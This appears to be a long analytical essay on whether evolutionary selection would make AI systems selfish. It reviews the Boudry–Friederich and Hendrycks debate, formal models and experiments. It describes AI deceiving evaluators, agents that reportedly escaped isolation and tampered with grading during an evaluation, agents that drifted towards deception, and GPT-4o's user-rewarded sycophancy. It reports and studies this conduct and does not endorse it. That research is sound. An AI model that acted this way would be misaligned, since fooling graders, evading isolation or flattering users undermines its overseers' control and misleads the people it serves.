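Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences that might undermine the comparison. The first is breadth of use. Regulators of reactors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes AI harder to regulate, but they don't see why it would favour selfishness, since people would test AI systems for many purposes and against many criteria. Boudry later adds that breeding dogs for many purposes changed them in many different ways. This is a fair reply if different traits are useful for different purposes. But some traits, such as persistence despite obstacles, are useful in most jobs, and many different customers might favour them at once.

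The second difference is that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand deep learning systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders always worked with limited understanding too, yet their selection was not blind. Breeders knew nothing of DNA, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

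This is correct, and it shows that opacity alone doesn't create pressure towards selfishness. But Boudry and Friederich also quote a passage in which Darwin contrasts human selection with nature's and identifies a difficulty with the human kind, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder who sees only behaviour selects for behaviour that looks good. A potato can look better than it is by accident, but an AI that understands how people judge it could make itself look better than it is.

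### Traits that hide from the selector

Hendrycks' worry about agents that behave well only during tests also applies to artificial selection, because people cannot select against selfishness they do not see. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish and sufficiently aware agent would try to subvert its own domestication. But an agent would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They add that, in a properly Darwinian account, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively. In their view, nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

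Hendrycks's argument is circular only if he uses deception to explain how selfishness arises. In the appendix he mostly uses deception to explain why selfishness would be hard to remove once it existed. Selection needs some initial variants, and flaws in training could produce a few rule-breaking systems.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an agent, of which 900 are honest, 80 cheat clumsily and 20 cheat only when nobody is checking. If a test removes the 80 clumsy cheats, the share of careful cheats rises only from 2% to about 2.2%. The test has favoured careful cheats over clumsy ones but given them no advantage over honest agents. If cheating also brings better results, so that customers take twice as many copies of each careful cheat as of each honest agent, careful cheats will be in the majority after six generations.

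Hidden selfishness therefore spreads only if it gives AI systems an advantage in use, their successors inherit it, and developers don't find it in the meantime. Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks does not show that all three conditions hold, but their reassurance depends on developers finding the selfishness in time.

Boudry goes further in his later essay on evolvable AI, arguing that apparent deception in language models mostly reflects the human writing they learned from. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI, he says, will write what a rogue AI would say. He adds that deceptive behaviour seems to reduce a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that show it. In *What Does AI Want?*, he also denies that a deployed model has any stake in deceiving people, since its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives.

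These two claims are hard to reconcile. If companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, a model that deceives people without being caught is more likely to keep its characteristics. The same is true of the moths in Boudry's own comparison, where selection favours wings that mimic something else even though the moth has no idea that it is deceiving anyone. His argument is stronger when he says that nobody has shown deceptive models outcompeting honest ones over many generations.

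### Feral AI and the exchange of 2026

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks' conclusion, that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for survival and reproduction over many generations without human supervision. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the ultimate soldier by letting millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out somebody setting up such a contest, or an accident that lets AI systems go feral. According to Boudry, the work led him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich now worries less about evolution but still worries about other routes to disaster.

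Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed central control, which nobody has over open-weights models. Even if a model's developer selected for docility, the platforms that use it might select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replied that this is still breeding, since medieval farmers produced their crops and dogs through countless separate decisions, with no central programme. That answers the charge that selection would become blind, but it makes the original argument less reassuring, because that argument relied on selectors who want docile AI and some of these selectors want something else.

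The three authors also pointed out that breeders mostly altered traits such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk, which did not affect people's ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control animals. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because, as he and Friederich say themselves, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

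In July 2026, Boudry condensed his case into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the three authors' view of how close it was "overstated". In their reply, published with the letter, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle. They argued that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

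Boudry responded that precaution can also harm people. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often. He still accepts special caution where a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. The precautionary principle, as Müller and colleagues quote it, calls for "cost-effective measures", so applying it still requires considering costs. Their rule about worst outcomes goes further than the text they cite.

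Boudry conceded that breeders of complex AI probably have to judge it only by its behaviour and that this carries some risk, but he again compared the practice with animal breeding.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he thinks some will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones. He observes that parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they live on, but notes that humans are an exception because they drove several large animals to extinction. That precedent worries people about AI because it involved a far more intelligent species meeting less intelligent ones. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with friendly AIs as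 well as with people, so his optimism depends on the friendly ones being capable and reliable.

Evidence from biology gives some support to both sides. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants become feral, describes how domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature. An AI that people selected for helpfulness might likewise be poor at finding its own computers and money. However, many domesticated species have gone feral.

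### AI systems that help design their successors

Boudry and Friederich's statement that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 needs updating. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is rough because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models.

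A model can lead research without controlling reproduction. When it plans and runs experiments, it supplies variation by proposing changes to its successor, and it takes part in selection whenever it decides which results to pursue. People still supervise that work, so by the usual test Claude remains domesticated. But that test is easy to meet. A company could approve every release even if its previous model had designed the candidates and written the tests used to choose among them.

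Boudry and Friederich argued that AI systems that improve themselves would plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. This is plausible, but, as with agents that rewrite their own code, a weaker Darwinian explanation does not make people safer. Dogs became gentle because the people choosing wanted gentle dogs. If AI systems did the choosing, their foresight would protect people only if the systems wanted what people want.

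Harmful traits could also grow without selection. In a 2026 report on how AI might come to develop itself, Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment, where a model departs from what its developers intended, could compound from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the report's warning that such cases might go on "growing more frequent but less understood". In the Price equation, this change belongs to the inheritance term, E_w(ΔZ), because each model differs from its predecessor in the same direction. It could happen in a single lineage with no competitors, even if people approved every version and never favoured the flaw.

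## Evidence from models, experiments and deployed systems

Soon after Hendrycks published his paper, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that it had no formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, he wrote, and he asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one before reaching such extreme conclusions. Cowen wanted the model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce the AIs that please them, and that they can make contracts with AIs, as they do with employees, and stop investing in any that shirk. He doubted that most people would choose ruthless assistants, since most don't look for ruthless staff.

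### Copying against retraining

Much of the dispute depends on two measurable quantities: how many more copies, if any, selfish agents leave than other agents, and how much of the selfishness retraining removes from one version to the next.

An invented example shows how selection and retraining interact. In a population of 100 agents, half are selfish. Each selfish agent leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each of the others leaves one. The next generation has 60 selfish agents out of 110, so their share rises from 50% to 54.5%. If developers retrain the copies before releasing them, and this removes the trait from 1 in 12 of the selfish ones, five agents change and there are 55 of each kind, so the share stays at 50%. If retraining removes the trait from 1 in 6, the number of selfish agents stays at 50 while the number of others grows every generation, so the selfish share shrinks towards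 zero, and it shrinks faster at higher removal rates.

If a selfish agent leaves *s* copies for every one that another agent leaves, selfishness dies out when retraining removes it from at least 1 − 1/*s* of the selfish agent's copies. If the selfish agent spreads twice as fast as its rivals, that threshold is half. Below the threshold, the trait persists however long retraining continues. For example, if selfish agents leave 1.2 copies for every one that others leave, and retraining removes the trait from 1 in 12 of those copies, the selfish share of the population climbs towards 50% even if it starts at 1%.

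In the Price equation, the copying advantage contributes to the selection term and retraining contributes to the inheritance term. The example assumes that retraining never gives the trait to an agent that lacked it, which favors developers.

### AIs that design their successors

In April 2026, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which comes closer to the model Cowen wanted. In Harris' model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide which systems get the computing power to do so.

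Biologists often model mutation as small random steps that later mutations can reverse. An AI could design a successor that has little in common with it, so Harris uses a branching tree instead. Each point on the tree is a program, its branches lead to the programs it might design, and no path returns to an earlier point. The amount of program *m* in the next generation is

y_m(t + 1) = Σ_n Q_mn × f_n × y_n(t)

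Here y_n(t) is the current amount of program *n*, and Q_mn is the probability that *n* designs *m* as its successor, which depends on how *n* works. People do not control Q_mn, but they do control f_n, the fitness of *n*, which is the computing power they allocate to its descendants.

Fitness does not always increase in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, selection has no alternatives to act on and fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well all its descendants do, so an excellent program that designs poor successors can lose to a mediocre one that designs good ones.

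Harris therefore adds a locking condition. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which is exactly as fit as the original and produces only exact copies of itself. Good designs then survive even if their other successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any reachable program can attain or approach.

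That result becomes worrying when programs can deceive the people evaluating them. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. If the best reachable capability adds 5 to fitness and the best reachable deception adds 2, the population approaches a fitness of 7. Only programs with both can reach that level, so selection maximises deception along with capability.

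In Harris' model, people control reproduction as breeders do, so the population is domesticated by the usual test. Deception spreads anyway, which weakens the claim that foresighted human design removes the danger.

But Harris assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators usually caught deceivers and cut off their computing power, as Boudry expects, deception would reduce fitness and, by the same theorem, selection would favour honest programs. Harris also leaves out human responses to what AIs do. The people in the model never learn from experience, whereas a breeder with any foresight would change the criteria after discovering a cheat.

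Locking also matters, because a locked copy is effectively one that nobody retrains. Suppose developers in the invented example removed the trait from a third of ordinary copies, twice the rate needed to eliminate it, but one copy in a hundred was locked. Each locked selfish agent would still leave 1.2 selfish successors, and their descendants would eventually take over. Old open-weights models that people keep running unchanged are a rough real-world example, though they would spread like this only if people copied them faster than newer models.

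Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Agents might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing from deceiving human evaluators. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows the limits of this remedy. During a capability evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that an independent investigation found much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. The paper adds that this does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The incident therefore isn't evidence of evolution, but it does suggest that replacing human judges with automatic ones can change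 the target of deception without removing the incentive.

### Good conduct as often as people reward it

In a model by Brennan and colleagues, human rewards can determine which agents reproduce. An agent must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these choices for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

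If the environment rewards completing the task 80% of the time and following the rule the other 20%, a lineage whose copies all pursue the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. It survives because some copies succeed whichever behavior is rewarded, although its average copy succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always pursues the task.

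In this model, the best-performing lineage breaks a rule exactly as often as people reward breaking it, whether that is never or one time in five. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the selectors. It also shows that selectors must be consistent to get good conduct, because occasional rewards for misconduct are enough to preserve it. The exact match depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on a wrong choice leaving no copies.

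An agent that has learned to follow a rule gradually unlearns it if developers later retrain it in settings where only completing the task counts. If the agent remembers all its experience, the retraining needed to erase the rule grows in proportion to how long the agent has followed it, but it can start breaking the rule well before then.

Both models work out what follows if misconduct brings more copies. Whether it does is a question for experiments.

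### A market that bred useless agents

Pilgrim and colleagues set up markets to observe selection among AI agents. Each market had 20 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. For 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

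In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced, so they broke even at 100 tokens. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gave the result to a new agent. In a neutral condition without money, they removed and copied agents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

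| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Inaccuracy was the undesirable trait that spread. Where tokens cost money, the successful prompts included an instruction not to show any working (one read "Silence is mandatory"), and without working the model usually got the sum wrong. The market rewarded short answers, and accuracy fell as a side effect because it was correlated with token use (0.82 across all the agents). In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

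No agent could have planned this, because the agents had no information about prices, bankruptcy or their own results, and neither did the model that rewrote the prompts.

Accuracy rose in the neutral condition even without selection, which suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, biased inheritance may explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines. In the market with token charges, selection had to overcome that bias, so the collapse in accuracy there is more convincing than the improvement under fines.

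Pilgrim and colleagues liken the behaviour of these cheap, useless agents to selfishness in Hendrycks' sense. The agents fit his broad definition, but they deceived nobody, and a customer who checked their work with a calculator would have noticed the problem at once. The researchers accept that such agents would probably fail where people check the work, but reply that in many domains people can't or don't. The experiment didn't test how well developers could correct the trait, and it used only one model.

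Harris' remedy is to select systems on objective tests of capability, and he assumes that capability and the ability to deceive people evolve independently. If the skills that make a system capable also made it better at deceiving people, this selection could spread the ability to deceive as a by-product.

### Selfish assistants and deceptive bidders

Other experiments come closer to selfishness in the everyday sense. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for games in which what is good for a player is bad for the group. They then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant and tended to copy users whose assistants had earned more. In larger groups, the population settled on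 mostly selfish assistants and did badly as a whole.

Group size matters in one of the games because players get back less of what they contribute as the group grows. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. Everyone ends up with two units if all contribute, and with one if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of the unit they put in. In a group of 64, the largest in these simulations of copying, they get back about 0.03 of it.

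The simulated users choose every assistant, so this is breeding, yet it leads to a result that hardly any of them would want. Breeders of docile dogs did not face this problem because each benefited from having a docile dog. However, the researchers supplied the selfish variants themselves, and the players were anonymous and could not negotiate. Willis and colleagues describe where imitation leads under these rules and do not present the result as a forecast.

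In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had six agents built on language models compete for contracts across 50 scenarios. Agents left free to revise their own strategies drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies could still work. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that each agent was rewriting its own instructions, so no population was under selection. The experiment shows that competition can introduce deception into a lineage, but not that deceptive lineages then leave more copies than honest ones.

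Selection has also favoured cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a donation game for ten generations and the top half of each generation survived to advise the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. All three models played by the same rules, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another. The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the change may have come from how the models revised their strategies rather than from selection.

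The history of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, includes two things that all of these experiments lacked: a developer who watched the results and stepped in, and customers who could complain to that developer.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the reversal under 29 April.

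Users' approval influenced both the update's training and OpenAI's decision to launch it. In training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

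The ratings changed a single model, so they biased inheritance. The trial was closer to selection, because it helped decide which of two variants hundreds of millions of people would use. Cowen was right that people would reproduce the AIs that please them. Here, this spread a trait that OpenAI's guidelines explicitly discourage, and OpenAI removed it within days.

In August 2025, pressure from users ran against OpenAI's plans. The company launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some of them had relied on the older models as therapists or friends (Goldman, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025). That weekend OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*),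 and Plus subscribers got the model back. Altman announced wider access on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025), and GPT-4o became a default option for all paying users (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

This fits Hendrycks' prediction that systems people grow attached to will persist. It doesn't show that users wanted extreme flattery, because OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before. Some users needed more time to move their work to another model.

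OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. When it announced the retirement on 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model in August only for paying customers. Business and education customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers kept access for longer, but OpenAI has scheduled the last two general versions of GPT-4o for shutdown on 14 January 2027.

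Some of what people liked about GPT-4o carried over to later models. OpenAI wrote that feedback from the model's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth. If information is what evolves, as Hendrycks' textbook holds, then retiring a model does not necessarily end the spread of its traits. Warmth is different from sycophancy, though, and OpenAI has continued to correct how its models talk to users. In March 2026, for example, it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which are well suited to keeping people in a conversation, whatever their origin.

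The case shows both user selection and developer correction. Users influenced which version OpenAI released and how long it kept the model, but OpenAI could still withdraw either. This was an easy case for correction because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model for a few days. A trait that users enjoyed but could not detect might have passed the same trial without later complaints. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o acted to secure its own return, so the case is weak evidence about agents that resist replacement.

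OpenAI's control over GPT-4o depends on keeping the model's trained parameters to itself, and some users want that to change. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that they were still campaigning eight months after the model's retirement. The earliest version of GPT-4o was due to shut down on 23 October, and on 7 October one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the parameters as an archive. That would make GPT-4o an open-weights model, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.
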